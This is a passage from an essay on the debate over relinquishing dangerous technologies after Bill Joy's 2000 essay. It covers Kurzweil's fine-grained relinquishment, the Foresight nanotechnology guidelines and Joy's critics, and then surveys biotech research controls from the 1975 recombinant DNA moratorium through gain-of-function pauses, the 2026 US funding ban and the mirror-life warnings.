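A large enough risk could still outweigh the cures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban delays treatments by ten years and that those treatments would have saved five million people a year. The ban would then lead to 50 million deaths. There were about six billion people in 2000, so lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million lives on average, slightly more than the ban would lose. Lowering it by only a tenth of a point would save six million, far fewer than the ban would lose, unless one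 also counts the people who would have been born later. Neither man estimated how much a ban would lower the chance of extinction.

Kurzweil's remaining objection was that a broad ban would drive research underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain it. Terrorists and other irresponsible people would then have "a monopoly on deadly expertise". This argument is probably stronger for states than for terrorists. People working in secret can't publish, recruit openly, order equipment freely or ask other experts why an experiment failed. A small group that can no longer draw on legitimate research may make no progress. A government has the resources to work in secret, as the Soviet Union showed with Biopreparat.

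A narrow ban also drives people underground, but because it outlaws only a few designs, thousands of legitimate experts can keep working on related technology. They can recognise a forbidden device and help design a defence against it. This is an advantage of narrow bans, though the same experts also publish results that an outlaw can use.

### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up specific dangerous designs while the wider field continues. His two examples, both from nanotechnology, were a Foresight Institute guideline against building anything able to copy itself in a natural environment, and a ban on self-copying devices that carry their own copying instructions.

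The Foresight rule came out of a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, whose participants included Drexler and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. It targets gray goo, or "global ecophagy", the more accurate name that Merkle and Robert Freitas prefer in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein 2006), a later draft of the guidelines, identifies the danger as an "autonomous replicator". Such a device contains the machinery to build a device like itself, the instructions for doing so and the means to read them, and without either the machinery or the instructions it can't replicate uncontrollably.

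Merkle's "broadcast architecture" takes away the instructions. It works roughly as follows.

1. A central computer stores the plans for building a device. The devices themselves store none.
2. The computer transmits encrypted instructions, and each device carries them out as they arrive.
3. The devices build copies, which have receivers and building machinery but again no plans.
4. When the operator stops transmitting, all the copying stops.

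If the devices double every hour and the operator notices a problem and cuts the signal after ten hours, there will be 1,024 of them and never more. If they stored their own plans, there would be about 17 million after 24 hours. A device that blows out of the window is also harmless if it's out of range of the signal, because it can't copy itself. The design also makes evolution much harder, because each new device gets its plans from the computer and so doesn't inherit copying errors as a bacterium does through its DNA.

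The design does little to stop someone who means harm. The operator of the central computer can keep transmitting. A thief who gets the plans and the encryption key can set up another transmitter. An engineer who has a working device and its plans can add a memory, turning it into the autonomous replicator that the design was meant to avoid. Jacobstein conceded that a determined and sophisticated group could do this, "with considerable difficulty". How much protection the design gives therefore depends on how hard it is to add the memory, which nobody could measure because there were no devices to modify.

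*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists other safeguards from the guidelines. Designers can make a device depend on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature, so that it stops working outside the factory. They can give it an expiry date. If it must carry plans, they can encrypt them so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint and the copy doesn't work. Each of these safeguards would help if another failed by accident, but a malicious builder would leave them all out.

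The rule was also very easy to accept, because nanotechnologists were promising not to build something that they couldn't build and probably didn't need. Drexler himself had concluded by 2004 that molecular manufacturing didn't need self-replicating machines. Jacobstein described factories full of specialised machines, any one of which would be as inert outside the factory as a light bulb out of its socket. In June 2000, Zyvex became the first company to endorse the principles. It employed both Merkle and Freitas, who had helped to draft them. Its president wanted funding agencies, even military ones, to require a pledge of adherence before paying for advanced work, which would have given the rule some force. But the endorsement is little evidence of what a company would do if the forbidden design were the profitable one.

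In April 2003 Kurzweil, who sat on Zyvex's board, and Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's president, testified before the House Science Committee. They later advised on amendments to a nanotechnology bill. The House version would have required a study of possible safety standards for self-replicating machines and for nanotechnology used as "human brain extenders" or in developing artificial intelligence, so it would have covered the technology of human-machine merger. The final law required only a one-time study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

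Neither of Kurzweil's examples covers biology or robotics, the other two fields that worried Joy. Living cells carry their own instructions, so the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, as Kurzweil acknowledged. He hoped that engineers would eventually replace DNA with nanotechnology that gets its codes from outside, but this would not affect germs that already exist. He didn't name any robotics design to give up, and a rule against storing plans would do little to restrain an intelligent machine that could run its own transmitter.

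### The computer-virus analogy

Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which copy themselves and had not existed a few decades earlier. Experts had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but programmers developed defences that worked fairly well. Kurzweil put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit from computers and networks, though he didn't show how he got the figure.

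Even if the figure is right, it's an average over many small losses, and it reveals very little about a single irreversible loss. Two technologies could each do harm that averages a tenth of one percent of their benefit per year. The first might do so steadily, through thousands of minor incidents, while the second does no harm in most years but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing everyone. After a century, users of the first would have lost a tenth of one percent of the benefit, while users of the second would have faced a nearly 10 percent chance of human extinction.

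A good record doesn't rule out the second kind of technology either. Computer viruses had been around for about twenty years, and even with a 5 percent chance of disaster every year, the chance of getting through twenty years without one would be better than one in three.

Defences against computer viruses also depend on being able to tolerate some infections. After a computer is infected, a programmer studies the virus, everyone else installs the update, and the victim restores the files from a backup. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, pointed out that users can disconnect from a network or switch off the machine, and that a threat to computer networks isn't a threat to humanity's existence. They meant this to calm people about viruses, but it also shows why computer viruses are a poor model for a plague.

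Kurzweil anticipated part of this objection. He replied that the lower stakes of computer viruses strengthen his case, because people are casual about both releasing them and responding to them, whereas a lethal threat would deter most pranksters and provoke a far more intense response. He was partly right, since fewer people would release a plague than a computer virus, and governments would spend much more to stop it. But Joy was never worried about pranksters, and an intense response can still come too late, as it did for millions of people in the Covid-19 pandemic despite vaccines within a year.

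### Brown and Duguid on social forces

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied within weeks of Joy's essay. They argued that he foresaw the technology but missed everything that slows technology down. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled 1950s forecasts that every home would have its own nuclear plant. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had greatly slowed nuclear power. In their longer 2001 version, they added that experts in 1974 had expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100.

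Their more recent case was genetically modified crops. The technology looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but its makers soon faced boycotts, lawsuits and new regulation. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered corn, then faced costs of hundreds of millions after farmers and grain buyers feared that it had got into other supplies. Joy later proposed compulsory insurance to make risky products too expensive to sell. In this case, the market had a similar effect without such a requirement.

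These cases count against Joy's claim that there are no brakes, and at least as much against Kurzweil's claim that nanotechnology was inevitable. If ordinary politics could cut nuclear power to a fortieth of what experts expected, then people can restrict a profitable technology that governments and large companies want, and Joy's proposal is less utopian than his critics claimed.

But social pressure works on technologies that the public can see. Neighbours can oppose a reactor's site or licence, farmers can refuse to plant seeds, and shoppers can refuse to buy food. This pressure does not reach a secret laboratory, and nuclear weapons spread to more countries in the same decades that reactors stalled. Social pressure is better suited to the kind of accident that Joy said worried him most, an ordinary business venture that goes wrong.

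Public pressure may also stop research that would make a technology safer. Brown and Duguid counted Monsanto's suspension of research on sterile seeds as a success. But Hughes (2007) observed in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that sterile seeds were the best way to keep engineered genes from spreading to other plants. A crop that can't reproduce in the wild is very close to what the Foresight guideline requires of a nanomachine. The protesters helped to block this safety feature, though they had good reasons to dislike a seed that farmers must buy again every year.

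Brown and Duguid made an ecological argument about self-replication. Malthus's arithmetic implied that the human population would be 256 times larger by 2000, but it had grown only sixfold, because growth depends on conditions that change. Similarly, a virus that is too deadly kills its hosts before it can spread. Brown and Duguid argued that artificial replicators would also depend on their surroundings, and that early ones would be too fragile to survive outside a laboratory, so society could control them by controlling those surroundings.

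This is convincing for the first clumsy nanomachines. Hughes cites Freitas's calculation that nanorobots could in theory consume all life on Earth in about a week, but adds that such machines would probably starve, burn themselves up or grow slowly enough for people to respond. The point about viruses is weaker. Natural selection tends to remove a virus that kills too fast, but somebody designing a weapon doesn't need it to last for generations and can choose a long delay between infection and illness.

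Brown and Duguid's treatment of robots has aged badly. They wrote that the intelligence of robots was "profoundly hampered by their inability to learn in any significant way", and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language or common sense of a five-year-old. They also reported that robotics experts at a conference in 2000, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace people, collectively answered zero. Engineers now build nearly all advanced AI through machine learning. A language model learns grammar, translation and programming from examples, without anyone writing the rules. Robots remain clumsy next to a child, and most AI systems don't go on learning from daily experience as a child does. But the inability to learn that Brown and Duguid described is no longer a reason to stop worrying about robotics, Joy's third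 field.

They still called for new institutions like those that followed industrialisation and the atomic bomb, and hoped that Joy's warning would prove false because people acted on it. This makes their optimism a little awkward, because it is justified only if enough people are too worried to share it.

### More, Dertouzos, and Gilder and Vigilante

Max More, a philosopher and cofounder of the Extropy Institute, thought relinquishment was wrong and impossible. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he wrote that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered medicine and military power. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave hateful ones armed. More saw that this objection also applies to Kurzweil's version, since careless or malevolent developers "will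 refuse even this fine-grained relinquishment". He concluded that open societies should speed up development and use their lead to build defences. Drexler had reached the same conclusion in 1986, and More's version has the same dual-use problem.

More compared Joy to Pascal, who argued that believing in God requires little sacrifice and might avoid an infinite loss. More objected that Joy made relinquishment look like a safe bet by ignoring what people would have to give up. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Pascal's argument works even if God is extremely unlikely to exist, since any chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. Joy was talking about a finite loss that he considered quite likely, and people buy insurance against much less likely losses. But More was right about the sacrifices, and Joy's argument works only if they are small.

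He also called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that kills everybody one at a time, and he wanted people to be as upset about it as about a sudden catastrophe. Each death may well be as bad for the person who dies. But extinction is a further loss on top of all the deaths, because when people die one at a time, others are born, and what the dead built and knew carries on.

More rejected Joy's aim as well as his method. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he said, it might not be the right choice for someone who values knowledge and progress above mere survival. Joy had already taken the opposite view. Stanford University's *Suggested Solutions* quotes him as saying that if unlimited knowledge puts everyone in danger of extinction, then "truth cannot be the highest goal". People may risk their own lives for knowledge, but More didn't explain why they may also risk the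 lives of people who would rather not.

More proposed that humans merge with machines. People would absorb advances in computing quickly and continuously, through devices connected to their bodies, so that humans and machines never became two opposing sides. This works only if the connections improve as fast as the machines do. They haven't, so merger is well behind the pace needed to keep people safe.

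Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at MIT, said that nobody could tell whether the technologies were safe. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* excerpts his magazine column, in which he asked whether cars had been good or bad for society on balance. He argued that if we can't answer that even with hindsight, we shouldn't decide in advance which technologies to forgo. He wanted to wait until the dangers were based on more than imagination.

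Kurzweil and Dertouzos then debated the point in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Kurzweil replied that we don't need to foresee every use of a technology to see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make self-replicating pathogens. I think he won on this narrow point. It was always easy to see that cars could kill pedestrians, even though it is hard to say whether cars were worth having.

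Dertouzos's advice to wait is also risky. If nobody can judge the consequences of research, nobody can tell whether it's safe to continue, and the first solid evidence that a self-copying plague is possible might be an outbreak. Ćirković has since proposed a map of possible technologies that would show in advance which ones are dangerous. Making it would require the foresight that Dertouzos thought we lack, and a good map would be just as useful to someone looking for a weapon.

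Dertouzos also made a more hopeful argument. He wrote that good and evil are in people, not in their tools, and that the ratio of good people to evil ones stays about the same through the ages, so the ratio of good uses to evil ones should too. But even with a constant ratio, the harm evil people can do depends on their tools. If one person in a million would kill everyone given the means, there were about 6,000 such people in 2000. They would be a problem for the police if they had axes, but a far greater danger if each of them could make a plague.

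In a 2001 article for *The American Spectator*, George Gilder and Richard Vigilante, two writers who favoured free markets, objected mainly to the politics of relinquishment, which they saw as a new excuse for governments to control science and business. Max More also expected it to end in authoritarian control. Joy's plan to inspect laboratories and their data gave them grounds for concern, but Kurzweil's alternative also involved surveillance. He wanted computers to help the police watch for misuse, and he cited the dispute over Carnivore, an FBI e-mail monitoring system, as a sign of the conflicts to come. A narrow ban might even need more surveillance than a broad one, because inspectors would have to find a few forbidden designs among much legal work.

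### How narrow should the restriction be?

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, agreed with Joy about the dangers but rejected his remedy. He argued that even a slight chance of such a large catastrophe deserved serious attention, but that countries would never ban technologies with so many good uses. They would also need the research to develop vaccines and other defences against both natural epidemics and weapons. Hughes thought voluntary codes such as Foresight's were a welcome first step that could gain some time, but he wanted international regulation, with agencies that could inspect laboratories and impose penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

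His evidence weakens the case for his own plan. He counted the refusal of governments and companies to open their laboratories among the main obstacles to global regulation, yet his system would need even more intrusive monitoring than international inspectors have attempted for nuclear power. He admitted that powerful international agencies might sound as quixotic as complete abolition. Regulation has one clear advantage over abolition, since a country can sign up and still keep the medicines and the profits. That should make agreement easier, but it also makes enforcement harder because inspectors can no longer treat the mere presence of the technology as a violation.

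One of Hughes's ideas for monitoring, taken from the Harvard biologist George Church, was to register every machine that synthesises DNA, program it to refuse dangerous sequences and sell it only to approved laboratories. This is the nearest thing biology has to the broadcast architecture. Nobody can make a germ fetch its instructions from a central computer, but a regulator might control the machines that write those instructions. That control ends once somebody has made the germ, because it then copies itself. For AI, Hughes thought the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant and that monitoring would have to cover the whole information network. As of 2026, he is wrong about the most advanced systems, because they depend on data centres.

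The choice of width involves a similar trade each time.

| What people give up | What they lose | What an inspector must find out |
|---|---|---|
| A whole field, such as nanotechnology | Most of its products and cures | Whether anyone is working in the field |
| A design, such as a replicator that carries its own plans | Little, if a safer design does the same job | How a particular device works |
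| A piece of knowledge, such as the genome of a deadly virus | Some research on vaccines and treatments | What researchers are about to publish |

Kurzweil wrote that any disagreement between him and Joy was over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how finely to separate what is forbidden from what is permitted. Both thought that technology should progress, that the dangers were real and that researchers should give some things up. Kurzweil had the stronger argument about relinquishing whole fields, mainly because it would also mean giving up cures. But his examples came from the easiest case, where a dangerous design was recognisable and unnecessary, while Joy was worried about dangerous designs that people would need and would not be able to recognise.

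In October 2005, Kurzweil and Joy wrote a joint article in *The New York Times* condemning scientists' online publication of the 1918 influenza virus genome as a recipe for bioterrorism. They called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, though these could apply only to genomes not yet published. Joy's most controversial demand in 2000 had been to limit knowledge as well as devices, and Kurzweil now accepted this for at least one kind of knowledge.

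## Controls on biotechnology research in practice, 1975–2026

Bill Joy thought scientists could give up dangerous research if they had the courage, while Max More thought careless and malevolent ones would ignore any ban. By 2000 there was already some evidence about who was right, because biologists had halted work on one of their most promising techniques 25 years earlier. Biologists and governments have tried several more halts since. Most arose from fear of dangerous germs and had nothing to do with human-machine merger, but they are still the best test of both claims because scientists had to stop experiments they wanted to do.

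### The recombinant DNA halt

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some of the first work took place in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, where experiments by two graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow, caused both fear and excitement (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg's group had joined bacterial DNA to DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in hamsters. After colleagues objected, Berg dropped a plan to put the combined DNA into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

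In April 1974 Berg brought together seven scientists, including James Watson and David Baltimore, and they wrote an open letter that appeared in *Science* that July. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. Their request did not cover most work in molecular biology. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

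The moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met lawyers, officials and reporters at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that they had few data on the risks and that some notable participants opposed the outcome. The conference decided that work should resume with precautions that matched the estimated hazard. Physical containment ranged from good laboratory practice to sealed, high-security rooms. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, much like the Foresight Institute's later idea of making nanomachines depend on an artificial vitamin. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued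 guidelines on this model in 1976.

Complying with the halt was fairly easy. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most of them depended on NIH or a similar public funder. They also depended on one another for materials. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who supplied an early tool for the work, asked recipients to promise not to use it for certain risky experiments. No company yet had a product to protect. Laboratories knew that a conference would soon reconsider the halt, so waiting would delay them by only a few months, and their rivals would be delayed too. Berg adds that the participants wanted the science to move forward and did not want others to write the rules for them.

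Commercial competition put more strain on the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to copy the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The team said that it destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. In 1978 Genentech, a company with no NIH grant to lose, became the first to make human insulin in bacteria. It used genes built by chemists, to which the strictest rules did not apply. A rival team at Harvard wanted to use human DNA and had to travel to a former germ-warfare laboratory in England for strict enough containment. Most companies did follow the guidelines voluntarily, and in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them binding on everyone in the city.

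None of this did any harm, because the experiments were far safer than people had feared. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years, with no documented hazard to public health. The halt therefore can't show that stopping prevents disasters, though it is good evidence that scientists can stop when they are worried. It was also much more limited than the relinquishment Joy wanted, because Berg's group asked people only to wait, and nobody had to give up gene splicing or the medicines they hoped to get from it.

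Berg doubted that the same approach would settle later disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells. In 1975 the scientists acted before opposition became entrenched, whereas later disputes involved economic self-interest and religious conflicts that a meeting of experts could not resolve. The guidelines remain in effect, but they still apply only to institutions that receive NIH funding. NIH (2026) has proposed a replacement that would also cover natural germs and toxins, again as a condition of its grants, and will accept comments until 19 October 2026.

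### The 1918 influenza genome

The recombinant DNA researchers had stopped before doing the experiments that worried them, but the argument in 2005 was about publishing finished work. Jeffery Taubenberger's group at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology had sequenced the last genes of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed perhaps 50 million people, and Terrence Tumpey's group at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recreated the live virus. *Nature* and *Science* published the results in early October, and anyone could download the full genome from GenBank, a public database.

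Kurzweil and Joy called publishing the genome "extremely foolish" in *The New York Times* on 17 October. In a passage that Boing Boing (2005) reprinted the same day, they described the genome as essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They argued that making and releasing the virus from its sequence would be easier than building an atomic bomb from a blueprint, because nobody would need plutonium or enriched uranium. Joy had made the same argument about all of GNR in 2000, but now he could cite a specific published sequence.

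Their proposal was narrower than anything in Joy's essay and did not ask scientists to stop studying the virus. In a paragraph preserved on the Politech mailing list, they suggested publishing specific insights, such as a mutation that might help explain the virus's unusual virulence, and sharing the complete genome only with scientists who gave security assurances. The Foresight Institute reported that they also wanted international limits on such publications and a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses. Kurzweil wanted the authorities to remove the sequence from the web as well, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'*.

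The scientists answered that knowing what had made the virus so lethal would help them recognise the next pandemic strain and develop drugs and vaccines against it. They also said that most people now had some immunity, because they had been exposed to the virus's descendants, and that existing antiviral drugs worked against it. Phillip Sharp, a molecular biologist at MIT, defended publication in an editorial in *Science*, arguing that nobody can forecast which findings will lead to new treatments. A new federal advisory board on biosecurity had read the *Science* paper shortly before publication and unanimously supported publishing it, asking only for added text on its public health benefits.

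The point about immunity is reassuring for this virus, but the next genome might belong to a germ that nobody is immune to. Sharp's argument would justify publishing almost anything, since nobody can forecast misuse either. Kurzweil and Joy had the stronger general argument, but they made it too late. GenBank exchanges its contents daily with sister databases in Europe and Japan, and Taubenberger's group had published five of the virus's eight gene segments in earlier years. A limit on publication has to take effect before the research is finished, and in 2005 the one body that looked at the paper in time could only give advice.

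### Pauses on making pathogens more dangerous

In late 2011 it became known that Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. "Gain-of-function" became a common name for research that gives a germ new abilities of this kind.

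In December 2011, the American biosecurity board asked the journals to withhold the details of the two studies. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year. During it, the board changed its mind, and both papers came out in full, though the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his to *Science*.

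The government imposed the next halt. In the summer of 2014, the public learned that federal laboratories had possibly exposed staff to live anthrax, shipped dangerous bird flu by mistake and forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. NIH then let ten of the 21 affected projects continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. To test drugs against MERS, researchers first needed an animal that could catch the disease, and getting one required an altered virus. This was a dual-use problem, because an experiment needed to develop a treatment also changed a virus in a way the halt was meant to prevent.

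During the pause, the two sides' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than a million. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, estimated in 2014 that each laboratory doing this work had between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. Fouchier accounted for the precautions in his own laboratory and estimated less than one outbreak in 33 billion years. A regulator weighing the risks against the benefits could have justified nearly any decision by choosing between these estimates.

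In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and replaced it with case-by-case review. A panel at the health department would examine proposals for research likely to create a more dangerous version of a germ that could cause a pandemic. It reviewed only the projects that NIH and other funders sent it, and they sent three in its first several years.

One gap in the American rules was that NIH relied on a grant recipient's reports to learn what had happened in a Chinese laboratory. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, had passed part of an NIH grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016, while the pause was in force, NIH allowed EcoHealth's coronavirus work to continue on condition that it report at once if an altered virus grew much better than the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also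 said that the viruses in question were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it.

The other episode took place at Boston University, where researchers combined parts of two strains of the Covid-19 virus in 2022. NIH officials said they should have heard about the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the work itself and did not need NIH's permission. The experiment took place openly in a licensed laboratory, with money from a different source, whereas Kurzweil and More had predicted that bans would drive research underground.

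### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

On 5 May 2025, the day before a stricter policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It called for a replacement policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. That summer, NIH suspended dozens of existing projects, including some on tuberculosis.

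The replacement arrived nearly eleven months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, permanently bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct germ. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes this as the first explicit prohibition. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads it as covering both the Fouchier and Kawaoka experiments and the revival of the 1918 virus. The new policy restricts making the virus, whereas Kurzweil and Joy had wanted to restrict publication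 of its genome, which is still online.

| Control | What it covered | How long it lasted | Who or what it affected | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause, 2012 | Making H5N1 spread more easily between mammals | One year | 39 researchers signed | Relied on goodwill, and the first results came out anyway |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Three years and two months | 21 projects, of which ten later resumed | Other viruses, and work without federal money |
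| Case-by-case review, 2017 | New grants likely to create more dangerous pandemic germs | Until May 2025 | Three projects in the first several years | Funders chose what to refer |
| Order and ban, 2025–2026 | Any germ, judged by seven outcomes | Still in force | Dozens of suspended projects | Privately funded work, and designs that exist only on computers |

The older rules relied heavily on lists of germs. A list is easy to check, but it can't include germs that nobody has thought of. Defining research by its outcome covers new germs but requires scientists to predict what an experiment will do, often when its purpose is to find out. The policy also has a middle category of "potential" gain-of-function research, in which a banned outcome is reasonably likely but not a substantial risk. Scientists may do this work with federal money if a new review board finds that it will not fall into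 the banned category.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the difference between the two categories ambiguous and warned that the policy would hinder preparation for outbreaks. It has a point, because an institution that gets the distinction wrong can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years, so a cautious one will avoid legal research close to the line. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends defined, objective criteria instead. Wain-Hobson replies, in effect, that no list could cover everything the life sciences will produce and that somebody has to judge the grey areas.

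Enforcement starts with researchers, who must state in writing whether their proposals are covered. Their institutions certify the statements, and each year the board may audit up to 25 percent of those that say a proposal is not covered. Even at that maximum, a laboratory that made false statements on four proposals would have only about a two-in-three chance of facing an audit (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68), and the auditor would still have to recognise the false statement. The arrangement works for honest scientists who want to keep their grants, probably nearly all of them. The business venture Joy described, which leads to an unforeseen disaster, would pass because its staff would truthfully report that they expected nothing to go wrong.

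According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. A university with federal grants must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop the work. A company with no federal money does not have to report it. Purely computational research, including the design of new germs, is also allowed unless it involves a country or organisation on a list of concern. The policy bars federal money for life-sciences research in the listed countries, but it does not bind foreign laboratories that receive no federal money.

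As of early October 2026, the ban is not yet fully in operation. The review board is due by about 18 October. One page of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), all the projects NIH has flagged remain paused until the board and the guidance are in place. Some have been paused for more than a year, at least twice as long as the entire recombinant DNA moratorium, and many of them may turn out to be permissible.

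### Mirror life

The scientists in these cases already knew how to do the experiments they stopped, whereas Joy had wanted scientists to stop before anyone knew how. The nearest example so far concerns mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Nobody can make one today, and Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) said the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away.

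In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it, and most antibiotics would probably do little. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that a mirror bacterium would start with a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients, and that some of the predicted harm is an extrapolation that nobody can confirm without creating the organism.

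Michael Dertouzos had told Joy to wait for evidence before giving anything up, but the decisive evidence about mirror bacteria could come only from the experiment that people are afraid of. The paper therefore reversed the burden of proof. It concluded, as the J. Craig Venter Institute announced, that scientists should not create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to AAI (2025), the paper asked funders to commit to refusing support for mirror life research and asked scientists to pause it.

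Several of the authors had hoped to create mirror bacteria. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Zimmer (2024) that a mirror cell would have been "a second tree of life". The warning wasn't entirely new. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* at a National Academies workshop, quoted a 1992 letter to *Science* that said mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and that its makers should consider this before starting. The field took 32 years to act on the letter, and during that time some of its members were working towards creating mirror life.

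Giving up mirror bacteria means losing very little. Enthusiasts had hoped to use them to make mirror proteins, which the body breaks down slowly and which could serve as long-lasting drugs. But chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, and the institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* recommends that this research continue. The forum essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* points out that the field is also small and has little funding. Many of the scientists who had been working towards mirror life signed the warning. This resembles the 1974 moratorium, except that nobody has set a date for resuming the work.

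Institutions have responded fairly quickly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief from March 2026, recommends setting international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium, but no binding international ban exists. In the United States, a footnote in the July 2026 policy includes the creation of mirror organisms in the funding ban. Private funders have mostly paid for discussion so far. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is asking forecasters whether any major non-governmental funder will adopt specific rules on mirror biology by the end of 2030.

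Scientists still disagree about where restrictions on mirror-life research should begin. Slides presented at the National Academies propose that nobody should fund or carry out research meant to establish "key enabling technologies" for mirror life, but some of these technologies are also used in ordinary medicine and biology. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell and was not meant to lead to one, but anyone making mirror life would also need to know how to assemble a cell. A ban on only the finished organism would be easy to define but would come dangerously late, while a ban that began much earlier would stop useful work unrelated to mirror life. The Straits Times article proposes closer scrutiny at each stage instead of a single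 red line, which seems sensible but would require reviewers in every country with the necessary skills.

The warning came with a 299-page technical report on why mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. The warning could hardly have persuaded other scientists without the report, but the report also publicized a possible weapon. Publishing it was probably the right choice because mirror bacteria were at least a decade away from being built. Publishing such a report would be much harder to defend if a competent laboratory could make the weapon within a year.

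### The conditions under which controls held

Controls did not work better when the research was more dangerous. Biologists complied most closely with the halt on recombinant DNA experiments, whose risk turned out to be tiny. The bird-flu experiments looked more dangerous, but they resumed after each pause.

Whether researchers stopped depended more on what they would lose by stopping. In 1974 they gave up a few months of work, and with mirror life they are giving up an organism with no essential use. Influenza researchers believed that stopping would deprive them of knowledge needed for vaccines, so they negotiated exemptions or waited for the rules to change. These cases support Kurzweil's view that narrow restrictions are easier to keep than broad ones, though mostly where the forbidden work was dispensable. They also support Joy's claim, which his critics denied, that scientists will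 stop voluntarily. Scientists have done so more than once, when the people who understood the work best raised the alarm themselves and trusted their rivals to stop too.

Researchers' dependence on a common funder mattered nearly as much. A funder can stop a project by letter, without inspectors. But it has power only over people who want its money, and Genentech and Boston University both found other funding. This gap in control would be far larger in fields where companies fund most of the research.

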